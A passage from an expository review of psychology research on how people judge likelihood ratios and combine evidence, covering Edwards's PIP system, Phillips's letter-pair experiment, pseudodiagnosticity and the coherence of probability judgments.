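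Weber and colleagues distinguish expected frequencies like these from frequencies that someone has observed. The imagined counts are the person's own probabilities multiplied by the number of worlds, so they contain no new information. The imagined sample can also be too small when the prior is low. If only one world in 10,000 contains a planned invasion, a thousand worlds probably contain none. Someone who only wants the likelihood ratio would do better to imagine 100 worlds with a planned invasion and 100 without, and ask how many of each have troops on the border. In this example the answers are 90 and 20, and they don't depend on the prior.

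The exercise might still help by making people think about why the evidence could appear if the hypothesis is false. Krynski and Tenenbaum found some support for this. Correct answers rose from 16% to 42% when they told people that harmless cysts can cause positive mammograms. In later experiments by Hayes and colleagues, explanations of this kind sometimes made errors smaller but did not reliably produce correct answers. These problems all gave people the rates, whereas someone thinking about the troops has to estimate the 90 and the 20 themselves.

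No published study appears to have tested whether imagining many worlds makes people's likelihoods, or the ratio between them, more accurate. The closest evidence is discouraging. In Du Charme's review, people who estimated sampling distributions for poker chips were in effect imagining the same draw many times, and their flat distributions made the two bags look more alike than they were.

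## Can people judge a likelihood ratio when asked for it directly?

In most of the experiments so far, people gave a posterior, and researchers inferred from it how they had treated the evidence. Edwards's team wanted direct judgments of the evidence, and turned to likelihood ratios after failing to judge the likelihood of its invented news items under each hypothesis separately.

### One ratio or two likelihoods

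The likelihoods for the decorated cake were so hard to judge because nobody has a feel for probabilities that small. Suppose, for illustration, that a cake with a flag and candied flowers has a probability of 1 in 1,000 whether or not war is coming, and that one candied flower in fifty is edelweiss. The cake with edelweiss then has a probability of 1 in 50,000 either way. Someone who judges the two likelihoods separately could easily be three times too high on one and three times too low on the other, which would make worthless evidence appear to have a likelihood ratio of 9:1. Someone asked for the ratio only has to notice that edelweiss has nothing to do with war, and can answer 1:1 without knowing how common such cakes are.

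Bayesian statisticians already knew that only the ratio matters, and Edwards admitted that the team should have taken this as a warning. Six hypotheses give fifteen ratios for each item, but five are enough because the rest can be found by division. The team therefore compared each kind of war with peace.

People could give these ratios, but nobody could check them, because there are no records of how often such cakes precede wars.

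### Letters at the beginnings and ends of words

Lawrence Phillips, whose doctoral dissertation forms a chapter of Edwards's 1966 report, needed evidence whose strength he knew exactly but his subjects knew only from experience. He used pairs of letters from the subjects' own writing. Six editors of the University of Michigan's student newspaper completed the experiment, and a computer had counted how often each pair began and ended words in each man's editorials. TH began words about 12 times as often as it ended them, HE ended words about 10 times as often as it began them, and IF began and ended words almost equally often. More than half of the thirty pairs Phillips used had ratios between 1:2 and 2:1.

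For each pair, the editors said whether it was more common at the beginning or the end of words in their editorials, and how many times more common. Then they imagined two bags, one filled with all their word beginnings and the other with all their word endings. Phillips told them that a coin toss had picked one of the bags, showed them ten pairs drawn from it, and asked for new odds after each. They did this for forty sequences and then judged the thirty ratios again.

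The correlation between the logarithms of the stated and true ratios averaged 0.50 the first time and 0.60 the second. The editors had some idea of which pairs were strong evidence, but at 0.60 the true ratios account for only about a third of the variation in their answers. The slopes measure how large their answers were, and a slope of 1 is correct. The table compares the second set of stated ratios with the ratios implied by the changes in each editor's odds.

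| Editor | Slope for stated ratios | Slope for implied ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.16 |

With the average slopes, an editor asked for the ratio would rate 10:1 evidence at about 4.7:1, but he would change his odds by a factor of only about 1.4 when he met the same evidence in a sequence. All six said they had watched for TH and HE during the sequences, and they treated most other pairs as nearly worthless. Only Editor 4 had a lower slope for his stated ratios than for the ratios implied by his changes in odds.

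These men weren't unusually cautious. In a training session with poker chips from 70–30 bags, they had moved 99% of the correct distance on average, although individuals ranged from 38% to 227%. With letters, they moved 29% of the way when the bag held beginnings and 8% when it held endings. Phillips thought this might be partly because the evidence was vaguer and there were thirty possible observations instead of two.

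Multiplying the stated ratios did not always give much better odds than the editors reached by themselves. One set of calculated odds pointed to the wrong bag, and another was more extreme than the correct odds. The editors tended to overrate how often pairs came at the beginning of words. In the first round, editor 3 would have rated a neutral pair at about 3:1 in favour of "beginning", and ten such errors multiply to about 59,000:1.

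Phillips measured this bias using the true ratios, then removed it. The calculated odds then fell between the correct odds and the editors' own. This is a fair way to find the sources of the errors, but nobody can make the same correction for real evidence because its true ratios are unknown. Edwards's summary calls the calculated odds "far superior", which is hard to justify without the correction.

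Eils and colleagues got a different result with sticks. Their students ranked single sticks better than the editors ranked letters, with correlations of about 0.8, but overestimated how strong the evidence was. The average slope was 1.77 when the two populations of sticks overlapped most, and 1.14 and 1.18 when they were easier to tell apart. The students probably ranked better partly because they had 99 sticks from each population in front of them throughout, while the editors had to rely on memory. Only the results with letters fit the prediction that people compress ratios towards a default. In both experiments, people were better at saying which evidence was stronger than at putting a number on its strength.

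More recent work also supports asking about the evidence. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (*Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, 2016) used the same materials to have people judge both the posterior probability of a hypothesis and the impact of the evidence on it. The impact judgments were more accurate and more consistent over time, and they predicted the direction of people's errors about the posterior.

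"Impact" isn't quite a likelihood ratio, though, since a person may take it to mean how many percentage points a belief should move, which depends on the prior. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, in *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, also report that people's judgments of impact aren't fully determined by the probabilities in the formal measures and, as their title indicates, also depend on uncertainty about those probabilities.

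### Forgetting the alternative

A likelihood ratio compares how well the evidence fits two hypotheses, but people often think about only one. Rusconi and McKenzie (2013), in *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing*, mention a patient with delusions who sees a police car in a busy street and concludes that the police are chasing her. The car fits her hypothesis perfectly, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1 because it fits the alternatives almost as well.

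Psychologists have studied a milder form of this in people without delusions. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash, and has either disease A or disease B. You know that 80% of people with A have a fever, and you may look up one more figure. To tell which disease the fever favours, you need the rate of fever in B. If that is 20%, the fever favours A by 4:1, and if it is 95%, the fever slightly favours B. Most people given this kind of choice instead look up a figure about the rash, so they have only one of the two figures needed for each symptom's likelihood ratio. When 65 senior medical students chose symptom information to decide between two diagnoses, 83% did not choose the information that Bayes' theorem required.

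In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981) use "pseudodiagnosticity" to mean selecting worthless data and then basing a judgment on them. They gave students four problems and told them after each whether their answer was right. Students who got the right answer almost always chose their data the same way the next time. A lucky guess therefore reinforces a bad method, so learning the outcome is a poor way to learn which evidence matters.

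The choice can be sensible. Someone who assumes that about half of people with B have any given symptom already has a rough ratio for the fever, and may learn more by asking about the rash. People's choices also depend on the setting. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1983 that people were more likely to ask about the alternative when the question named it. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* reports that the relevance of the first feature people hear about determines whether they choose the useful figure. It also cites earlier research suggesting that people seek diagnostic evidence more readily when choosing between two actions than between two hypotheses.

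This is a good reason to ask for a ratio the way Edwards's team did. Their question named both war and peace, so subjects could hardly avoid thinking about peace. But people can still answer a question about two hypotheses by considering only how well the evidence fits one of them.

### A good question and a telling answer

Another mistake is to judge how informative an answer is by how informative the question is. The standard experiment is set on an imaginary planet, Vuma, with equal numbers of two invisible creatures, Gloms and Fizos. If 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos drink gasoline, asking a creature whether it drinks gasoline is useful, but the two answers are not equally informative. "Yes" favours Glom by 90 to 50, or 1.8:1. "No" favours Fizo by 50 to 10, or 5:1. Since the priors are even, the correct posteriors are 64% for Glom after "yes" and 83% for Fizo after "no", a difference of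 19 points.

Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, found that people may be good at choosing questions but do not see how much the answers can differ in strength. In their first experiment, people's posteriors after "yes" and after "no" differed by 6 points on average, when they should have differed by 19. They suggested that people judge each answer by the difference between its percentages under the two hypotheses. This is a sensible way to choose a question, but it makes the two answers look equally strong, because the difference is 40 points for both "yes" (90 minus 50) and "no" (50 minus 10).

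Rusconi and McKenzie noticed that this explanation doesn't fit all the data. When "yes" was the more informative answer, people's posteriors differed by 11 points. When "no" was more informative, they differed by only 2 to 4 points, although the percentages were always 40 points apart. People seem to have particular trouble using the absence of a feature as evidence. This can matter a lot because absence is sometimes much stronger evidence than presence. If 98% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos have a feature, its presence favors Gloms by about 2:1, but its absence favors Fizos by 25:1. A detective would make the same mistake by overlooking the absence of a suspect's fingerprints from the home of a friend the suspect often visited.

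In their own experiments, Rusconi and McKenzie found that people also did the reverse and saw a difference between equally strong answers. People became more sensitive to the strength of the answers when they saw the percentages of creatures without the feature as well as those with it. Familiar material also helped in an earlier study by McKenzie, where people did better with the heights of men and women than with creatures on a planet.

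### Strength and weight

Griffin and Tversky's 1992 experiments, which also produced the data on strong priors, showed a different error in judging evidence. The researchers distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how much of it there is or how credible it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength but low weight.

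With coins, both can be measured exactly. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the question is whether that side is heads or tails. As with the poker chips, only the surplus counts, and each surplus head multiplies the odds on heads by 3/2, so

log likelihood ratio = number of spins × (share of heads − share of tails) × log(3/2)

The number of spins is the weight of the evidence, and the difference between the shares of heads and tails is its strength. The formula multiplies the two, so they matter equally. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have a surplus of five heads, so both give a likelihood ratio of 7.6:1. But people were much more confident after the five heads in a row. They paid attention mostly to the share of heads and too little to the number of spins, so they overrated small, one-sided samples and underrated large, more balanced ones.

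Real evidence often combines a striking message with a doubtful source. According to *Diagnosticity and the base rate effect*, judging by resemblance can let a description overwhelm the base rate even if its source is unreliable, as with Tom W. Suppose an agent who is right 60% of the time, whether or not a government has decided to attack, reports that it has. The report's likelihood ratio is only 60 to 40, or 1.5:1, even though an actual decision would settle whether an attack was coming.

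### What the scale and the training suggest

The way people give their answers affects the likelihood ratios they state, as it affected posteriors in the chip experiments. In the war exercise, people set levers on a logarithmic scale with six ranges, the highest ending at 1,000,000:1. Nobody who gave ratios went beyond the first range, which ended at 10:1. About 90% of their answers were between 1.1:1 and 1:1.1, and fewer than 1% were stronger than 2.5:1.

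People in the exercise may have been right to answer "no effect" nearly every time, since the items were meant to be weak. But the experimenters had also told them that most items would mean nothing and only a rare item would deserve 2:1. During training, the experimenters discussed the group's practice ratios and argued that some should be larger or smaller. So the typical size of the ratios people gave partly reflects what the experimenters thought. People gave an item nearly the same strength when it appeared again in another scenario, but it is easy to be consistent when the answer is nearly always the same.

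People also adjust their likelihood ratios when they can see the resulting probabilities. According to Eils and colleagues, Barbara Goodman reanalyzed five studies in 1973 and concluded that such feedback makes judgments less extreme, and that it probably affects their extremeness more than anything else. Someone who sees that a ratio of 5:1 would raise the probability of war to 95% may lower the ratio until the probability looks reasonable, and the ratio is then no longer an independent judgment of the evidence.

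### "Some other war"

Even a person who makes no mistakes can't give a single likelihood ratio if a hypothesis is too vague, like the bag that is "not mostly red". In the war exercise, the vague hypothesis was "some other major conflict". The scenario writers had three conflicts in mind but did not tell the subjects what they were: a war between Russia and China, a revolution in Europe, and a European attack on the United Arab Republic.

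The ratio of such a catch-all to peace is an average of the ratios for the conflicts inside it, with each one weighted by its share of the catch-all's probability:

ratio for the catch-all = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃

Suppose a report of street fighting in several European capitals favours revolution over peace by 20:1 and has no bearing on the other two conflicts, whose ratios are 1. If all three conflicts are equally probable, the ratio for "some other major conflict" is 22/3, or about 7.3:1. If revolution accounts for only 5% of the catch-all's probability, the ratio is just under 2:1. Two people who agree on the ratio for each conflict can therefore state very different ratios for the catch-all if they disagree about how probable each conflict is.

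The ratio also changes as evidence arrives. If three conflicts are equally probable at the start, the first report raises revolution's share of the catch-all from 33% to 91%. A second, independent report of the same kind then has a likelihood ratio of about 18:1. The two reports together have a ratio of 134:1, but someone who assigned 7.3:1 to each and multiplied would get only 54:1.

Researchers have mistaken real dependence between items of evidence for an error by their subjects. In 1964, Fox and Hackett gave people the same items in opposite orders and found that their estimates for each item changed with the order. They concluded that people fail to treat items of evidence as independent. Phillips pointed out that one hypothesis in that experiment was specific and the other vague, so the strength of an item should have depended on what came before it.

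Edwards suggested leaving the catch-all hypothesis, "some other major conflict", out of the calculation and judging informally whether any listed hypothesis fits the facts well enough to justify ignoring the catch-all. If the catch-all becomes probable, he thought, someone should identify the specific conflicts it covers and process the evidence again. This requires new ratios, because a ratio for the catch-all does not measure how strongly the evidence favoured each specific conflict.

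## Does it help to let a computer combine people's likelihood ratios?

People overrated the evidence from painted sticks when they judged them one at a time, but underrated the total when they judged several together. Edwards had expected the second error and designed a system called probabilistic information processing (PIP) to avoid it. People judge the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and a computer multiplies the ratios.

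### How the system works

Edwards described PIP as a warning system for a military headquarters. People list the hypotheses before any reports arrive, because the computer can't generate them. Someone also has to choose the prior odds. Edwards thought this choice hardly mattered in a busy warning system, because incoming reports would outweigh it within minutes unless the starting probability was very close to 0 or 100%.

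When a report arrives, an operator compares two hypotheses at a time and says which makes the report more likely, and how many times more likely. The computer multiplies the current odds by that ratio, and the result becomes the prior odds for the next report. With five hypotheses and 100 reports, the operators must supply 400 ratios. A senior officer watches the output and can overrule it if it is absurd.

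Suppose the hypotheses are peace and five different wars, and the odds are 5:1 in favour of peace over each war, so peace is 50% likely and each war 10%. The operator judges the next report to be twice as likely if China is about to attack Japan as if peace will continue, and equally likely under peace and the other four wars. The computer doubles the odds of a Chinese attack against peace, from 1:5 to 2:5, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The probability of that attack rises to 18%, while peace falls to 45% and each of the other wars to 9%. The operator doesn't need to see these figures, and Edwards thought it better to hide them, in case operators adjusted their ratios to suit the overall result.

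### Eighteen crises in 1975

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) is the journal article on the main test, which was set in the imaginary world of 1975. Edwards had described the test two years earlier in his report to the Air Force. The team taught 75 male students the history and politics of the invented world for about ten hours, gave them a difficult exam, and kept the 36 with the highest scores. Two later left, and the other 34 worked through 18 crises of 60 reports each. After every report, they compared each of five wars with peace, which they did in four different ways.

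| Group | Students | Answer after each report | Who combined the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 8 | Likelihood ratio for that report alone | Computer |
| Odds | 10 | Odds of war, given all reports so far | Student |
| Probability | 6 | Probability of war, given all reports so far | Student |
| Insurance | 10 | Fair price for a policy that pays 100 if war breaks out | Student |

The insurance group was the team's attempt to imitate existing practice, in which a commander looks at the evidence and decides what to do.

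The groups agreed well about which wars the evidence favoured. On a logarithmic scale, PIP's final odds correlated with those of each other group at between 0.86 and 0.90. But PIP's odds varied much more from one crisis to another. For every 10-deciban rise in PIP's odds, the odds group's rose by an average of 4.2 decibans, the probability group's by 3.9 and the insurance group's by 2.7.

| PIP | Odds group | Probability group | Insurance group |
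|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 for war | 4.0:1 for war | 4.6:1 for war | 1.9:1 for war |
| 19:1 for war | 2.0:1 for war | 2.4:1 for war | 1.2:1 for war |
| Even | 1.7:1 for peace | 1.3:1 for peace | 1.9:1 for peace |
| 99:1 for peace | 11.9:1 for peace | 7.7:1 for peace | 6.6:1 for peace |

The top row became the headline result, which the summary of the 1968 article gives as 99:1, against 4.5:1 for the next best system. But the table's figures come from straight lines fitted to the final odds, and the graphs of those odds are labelled only up to 10:1 for war. So the 99:1 seems to be an extrapolation rather than odds the PIP group reached for any of the crises.

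Most of the difference between the groups came from a small number of judgments. The average PIP student gave 5,400 ratios, of which about 105 were stronger than 2:1. In the other groups, the changes in a student's answers implied only 10 to 16 ratios that strong. When a report reappeared in another crisis, the ratios from 27 of the 34 students typically varied by less than 3%.

### Larger conclusions or better ones?

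The experiment never determined whether a war broke out in this world, so it had no right answers. Edwards argued that even when the truth is known, it can be a misleading standard for judging people's estimates. Suppose someone picks the mostly red bag of chips, but five of the first six chips drawn from it are blue. One person says there is a 45% chance that the bag is mostly red, and another says 5%. The first gives more probability to the truth, but the second has used the evidence better, since the correct probability given those chips is 3%.

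Edwards therefore preferred to compare systems that eventually agree on which hypothesis the evidence favours by how much information they need to get there. The best system needs the least, provided that its conclusion changes just as easily when the evidence changes. By this standard he judged PIP more than twice as efficient as the odds group. His report describes it as four times as efficient as the insurance group in one place and five times in another, though the slope implies about 3.7.

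This standard rewards exaggeration. If the computer had squared every ratio before multiplying, PIP's odds would have moved twice as far in response to the same judgments. All three slopes would have halved, and PIP would have looked twice as efficient, although nobody had learned more from the reports. Squared ratios would also meet the requirement to change one's mind easily, because they reverse a conclusion faster. The slopes show that PIP reached more extreme conclusions than the other groups, but not which group was closest to the truth.

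The experiments with chips and heights make it likely that the other groups were too cautious, but PIP may have been overconfident. At the average slopes from the experiment with sticks (0.37 for totals and 1.36 for single ratios), people given evidence worth 99:1 in total would reach about 5.5:1 on their own, while a computer multiplying their separate ratios would reach about 520:1. The computer's answer would be closer in decibans, but overconfident.

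Multiplication also magnifies any consistent bias in an operator's ratios, whereas random errors partly cancel over many reports. In crises where the odds group ended where it started, at 5:1 for peace, PIP ended at about 12:1. A bias of 1.5% towards peace on each of the 60 reports would be enough to produce that difference. A bias of 10% per report would make the final odds wrong by a factor of about 300.

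### Tests with a right answer

Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, ran an earlier test in which the truth was known. An imaginary enemy dropped 40 bombs, one on each section of a map, and followed one of three strategies, which were to aim only at military, only at industrial or only at civilian targets. The bombs tended to miss, by more in some versions of the test than in others. Eighteen students used both methods. In some sessions they gave the probability of each strategy after every bomb. In others they judged how likely the bomb was to land where it did if the enemy was using each strategy, and a computer worked out the strategies' probabilities.

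In all but one version of the task, the computed probability of the right strategy rose higher and sooner than the students' own estimates. When the bombs were less accurate, the students' estimates got worse, while the computed ones hardly changed. But both methods always ranked the right strategy first, so the computer was not right more often.

The task was also very easy. A single bomb could have a likelihood ratio of 60:1 or more, and a computer using the true probabilities reached near-certainty after two to four bombs. With evidence this strong, even very poor judgments are good enough. If someone rated every bomb at only 1.5:1 in favour of the right strategy, a computer multiplying those ratios would still reach 97% after ten bombs.

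Kaplan and Newman admitted that the students' apparent caution was partly an artefact. They didn't require each student's three probabilities to add up to 100%, and rescaled them afterwards, so a student who wrote 70%, 30% and 30% was recorded as giving the likeliest option only 54%. Some students also said they were "quite sure" and then wrote 60 or 70%. According to Edwards, PIP did slightly worse than people working alone in a more complicated follow-up.

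Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965) ran a tougher test at Ohio State University, described in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*. They invented an aggressor that massed forces near its borders. Each build-up followed one of eight plans, and 25 features of the build-up, such as the number of air squadrons, gave clues to the plan. The experimenters chose the features at random, using fixed probabilities for each plan, so every case had a right answer and the features were conditionally independent.

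Four experienced students counted how often each feature had occurred with each plan. Each student used these counts to estimate the probability of every feature under every plan, and a computer combined the estimates. The students also gave their own probabilities for the eight plans. At the next session they learned which plans had been true. Because the students could rely on counts, this experiment mostly tested how well people combine evidence rather than how well they judge it.

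Over 30 sessions, the computer's first choice was the true plan in 387 of 716 cases (54%), compared with 339 (47%) for the students. The computer also gave the true plan a higher probability at first, but the students caught up after about 15 sessions. The computer may have done better partly because it used all 25 features. A questionnaire indicated that the two weaker students were still ignoring at least eight of them after 28 sessions.

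In a second experiment, Schum and colleagues made the reports vaguer and changed the links between features and plans every ten sessions. This time the students gave the true plan a higher average probability than the computer did, although the students' and the computer's first choices were right about equally often (406 and 400 times out of 720). With the vaguest reports, the computer was right 136 times and the students 121, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

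Schum and colleagues thought the students' higher probabilities reflected more certainty than the evidence justified, because the students faced no penalty for overconfidence and writing 100% next to one plan was easier than dividing it among eight. These students would have beaten the computer under the standard used for the 1975 crises, which assumes that more certain conclusions are better.

So people don't always need the computer to correct their caution. The Ohio State students' caution disappeared after weeks of practice in which they regularly learned the right answers. Someone judging whether a war is coming rarely gets that kind of feedback. Schneider's 1965 study of nurses doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knew the right odds for their patients.

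### Two reports of one fact

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once you know which hypothesis is true, which is called conditional independence. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, complained that textbooks confuse this with ordinary independence, which two relevant pieces of evidence almost never have.

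One of his examples in the Air Force report was an army that cancels all leave while its government recalls its diplomats. Suppose war has a probability of 50%, and each event has a probability of 80% if war is coming and 20% if it isn't. The probability of a recall is then 50%, and it rises to 68% once the army cancels leave. The two events are correlated, but only because both are signs of war, so it is correct to multiply their likelihood ratios of 4:1 to get a combined ratio of 16:1.

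Now suppose an embassy reports that troop trains are moving towards a border. The probability of such a report is 50% if an attack is coming and 10% if it isn't, a ratio of 5:1. A newspaper then prints the same story, which it got from the embassy. The newspaper adds nothing, so the two reports together are still worth 5:1. A computer that treats them as independent will square the ratio:

5 × 5 = 25

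With prior odds of 1:5, the correct probability of an attack is 50%, but the computer calculates 83%. A second newspaper with the same story would raise the computer's answer to 96%.

Even a suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the newspaper simply repeats whatever the embassy says, and otherwise it has its own equally good source. After the embassy's report, the newspaper's story has this likelihood ratio:

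(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.4

The two reports together are then worth 6.8:1, much closer to one report than to two independent ones.

Edwards proposed that operators judge each report in light of any earlier reports connected to it. An operator who did this would give the copied story a ratio of 1:1. This solution is right in principle, but an operator judging the sixtieth report would have 59 earlier ones to consider. That removes much of PIP's appeal, which was to break a hard problem into small, separate judgments.

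The experiment with the 1975 crises avoided this difficulty because the writers tried to ensure that any report could appear with any other, in either order. The students found it strange that events never developed. Edwards called this by far the least realistic feature of the experiment and conceded that it arguably suited PIP especially well. He expected PIP to keep its lead if events did develop, though the lead might be smaller.

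A related problem arises when evidence passes up a chain of people and each treats the previous person's guess as a fact. In an example Edwards gave in 1971, a photo interpreter thinks a blob is a tank, an analyst writes that the enemy is moving tanks, and a senior analyst concludes that an attack is imminent. Suppose tanks would be there in 50% of cases if an attack were coming and 5% if not. Knowing for certain that tanks were there would then give a likelihood ratio of 10:1 for an attack. But if the interpreter reports tanks 80% of the time when they are there and 20% of the time when they aren't, the report's likelihood ratio is only about 2.2:1. Edwards expected people at the top of such systems to be overconfident. He wrote that methods for correcting the problem existed but nobody was using them yet.

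### What it costs not to multiply

People who are wary of multiplying can make equally serious mistakes. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two conditionally independent tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of babies who test positive on test B. How likely is the trait in a baby who tests positive on both?

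These percentages are posteriors, so we first recover the likelihood ratios by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds of 1:99. Test A takes the odds from 1:99 to 7:3, a ratio of 231. Test B takes them from 1:99 to 1:4, a ratio of about 25.

posterior odds = 1/99 × 231 × 24.75 ≈ 58

The probability is 98.3%. A result of 20% sounds like evidence against the trait, but it is 20 times the base rate.

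Piccione and Rubinstein put three versions of this problem to 281 people, mostly describing the trait as very rare instead of giving a figure. Only 1 to 3% gave an answer in the right range, and only about a fifth gave a figure higher than the one from the stronger test alone. Many averaged the two percentages or just used the higher one. In another version, the base rate was 20%, which makes test B worthless and the correct answer 70%. People again used much the same rules, although 17% did say 70%, some of them perhaps only because it was the higher figure.

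For the newborns, averaging gives 45% when the answer is 98%. The 98% assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, as specified in the question. If test B came out positive whenever test A did, for instance because both react to the same harmless protein, the second result would add nothing and the answer would be 70%.

Multiplication is therefore safest with a few strong pieces of evidence from clearly separate sources. Edwards designed PIP for the opposite situation, in which a headquarters has many weak reports and must rely on their quantity to make up for their quality. People's own totals are likely to fall furthest short in that situation, but shared sources and small biases in the individual ratios also cause the largest errors there.

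### What became of the idea

In PIP, an expert judges each piece of evidence and a computer combines the judgments. By 1971 researchers could also fit a statistical formula to an expert's past judgments and use it to judge new cases. Edwards wrote that both approaches worked and that "no one has even begun to ask which works better, when".

Edwards was still working on ways to collect the ratios in 1977, when he and his colleagues published the experiment with painted sticks. That experiment asked people for an average, which was meant as an easier alternative to asking for every ratio. Meanwhile, the CIA tried versions of the method with its own analysts, on real questions whose outcomes would eventually be known.

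## Do people's stated priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors agree with one another?

Phillips asked newspaper editors to judge pairs of letters. When he asked them for a likelihood ratio, most rated the evidence as much stronger than the change in their own odds implied. Anyone who wants to use a stated ratio needs to know how common such mismatches are and what they mean.

### A test with three questions

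A researcher can ask someone separately for the prior, the likelihood ratio (or the two likelihoods) and the posterior, then compare the stated ratio with the one implied by the prior and posterior. Psychologists call a person's probabilities coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, even if they are inaccurate.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an invasion at 20% and says that troops on the border are four times as likely if an invasion is coming as if one isn't. After seeing the troops, they put the chance at 70%. Their odds have gone from 1:4 to 7:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9.3, more than twice the one they stated. At least one of the three answers has to change, but the rules of probability don't determine which. They could make the answers coherent by lowering the posterior to 50%, raising the likelihood ratio to 9.3, or raising the prior to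 37%.

Agreement doesn't show that the answers are accurate, either. Someone who answers 75% in the twelve-chip exercise and states a ratio of 3 is coherent but far from correct. Someone who chooses a posterior and then works out the ratio that would justify it will also give answers that agree.

The source of an error is hard to find even with many answers from each person. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, points out that a person who seems to update too much may be overrating the evidence, neglecting the prior or leaning towards a hoped-for result. In his experiment, people saw balls drawn from one of 99 urns, each with a different percentage of red balls. They gave a probability to each possible percentage after one series of draws, and again after another. The group as a whole seemed to overrate the evidence and neglect the prior when his statistical model allowed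 only for those two biases, but only neglect of the prior remained when it allowed for more. The most common bias in individuals was reading too much into a run of one colour.

### The early checks

In the 1960s, such checks suggested that people's stated probabilities agreed well with one another. Cameron Peterson and colleagues published one in 1965, and *Accuracy and Consistency in the Revision of Subjective Probabilities* (Beach, 1966) reported four more experiments. Beach found that people were extremely consistent under all conditions, and that their consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. They seemed to apply something like Bayes' theorem to whatever probabilities they held at the time, whether or not those probabilities were correct.

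This is hard to reconcile with the editors' answers, or with the studies in which people's overall odds fell short of the product of their separate likelihood ratios. The likely reason is the one behind Edwards's objection to the misperception studies. As Du Charme notes, the experimenters had typically asked for the likelihood of a whole sample, not of single items. People seem fairly consistent when both questions are about the same body of evidence, and much less so when they judge the items separately and have to combine those judgments themselves.

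### Correct reasoning with random errors

More recent work tests coherence with everyday events. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting, but misread some cases at random. If the chance of misreading a case is d, the average estimate of a probability P is

average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

When d is 0.2, a true probability of 90% becomes an estimate of 74% and 10% becomes 26%, while 50% does not change. Estimates move towards 50% because, when an event is common, there are more "yes" cases to misread as "no" than "no" cases to misread as "yes".

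These errors cancel in some combinations of answers. Suppose 50% of days are cold, 60% are rainy, 40% are both and 70% are at least one of the two. The first two figures must add up to the same total as the last two, here 110%. With d at 0.2, the average estimates are 50%, 56%, 44% and 62%, so the two totals still match, at 106%. The errors don't cancel when people judge cold, rainy days and cold, dry days separately. Their average estimates are then 44% and 26%, which add up to 70%, although they put all cold days at 50%. The model predicts that this excess, here 20 percentage points, will always equal d.

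*A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) extends the idea to questions such as how likely rain is on a cold day. It assumes that people recall days they remember as cold and count those they also remember as rainy, and that they can make errors in both steps. Multiplying their answer by their estimate of the share of cold days gives the share of days remembered as both cold and rainy. Multiplying the estimated chance of cold on a rainy day by the estimated share of rainy days gives the same result. The two products should therefore be equal on average, as Bayes' theorem requires, even though each estimate is biased.

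Costello and Watts analysed the answers of 60 of the 62 University College Dublin students who answered fifty questions about Irish weather. The difference between the two products averaged −0.01 in one group and 0.00 in the other. The average excess was 0.235 in four combinations where the model predicts an excess of d, and 0.12 in four others where it predicts half as much. It is hard to see why people using unrelated shortcuts would produce this pattern.

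The students were much less coherent as individuals than as a group. The standard deviation of the difference between the products was 0.12 in one group and 0.16 in the other. Dividing a person's difference by the probability of the evidence gives the gap between their stated posterior and the one implied by their other answers. If the evidence has a probability of 30%, a difference of 0.12 means a gap of 40 percentage points.

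Critics object that people make some errors more often than the model predicts. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination. In some tests, over 80% of people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the simplest version of the model, random errors should cause at most half of people to make this mistake. Costello and Watts reply that better-controlled studies find rates of 10 to 50%. Crupi and Tentori (2016) argue in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* that recent experiments still contradict the model on this point.

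### Caution instead of noise

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, make many of the same predictions without assuming that people misread anything. They think people recall or imagine a few cases, then move their estimate towards 50% because so few cases are an unreliable guide. For example, someone who remembers only one throw at a coconut, a successful one, shouldn't expect every throw to succeed. If they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, they estimate the chance of success at two in three.

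If a person recalls N cases and adds β imaginary ones of each kind, the average estimate follows Costello and Watts's formula, with

d = β ÷ (N + 2β)

With eight recalled cases and one imaginary case of each kind, d is 0.1. The adjustment usually makes each estimate more accurate but the whole set less coherent, so if Zhu and colleagues are right, better estimates come with some incoherence.

The two models differ on conditional probabilities. Costello and Watts assume that people misread both the condition and the event. Zhu and colleagues assume that people imagine only cases in which the condition holds, then adjust the answer as they would any other. The table shows the average answers under each model for a hypothesis with a prior of 5% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, with d at 0.1.

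| | Prior | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Ratio of the likelihoods | Posterior | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 17.4% | 4.0 |
| Reasoning plus noise | 14% | 41% | 26% | 1.6 | 20.4% | 1.6 |
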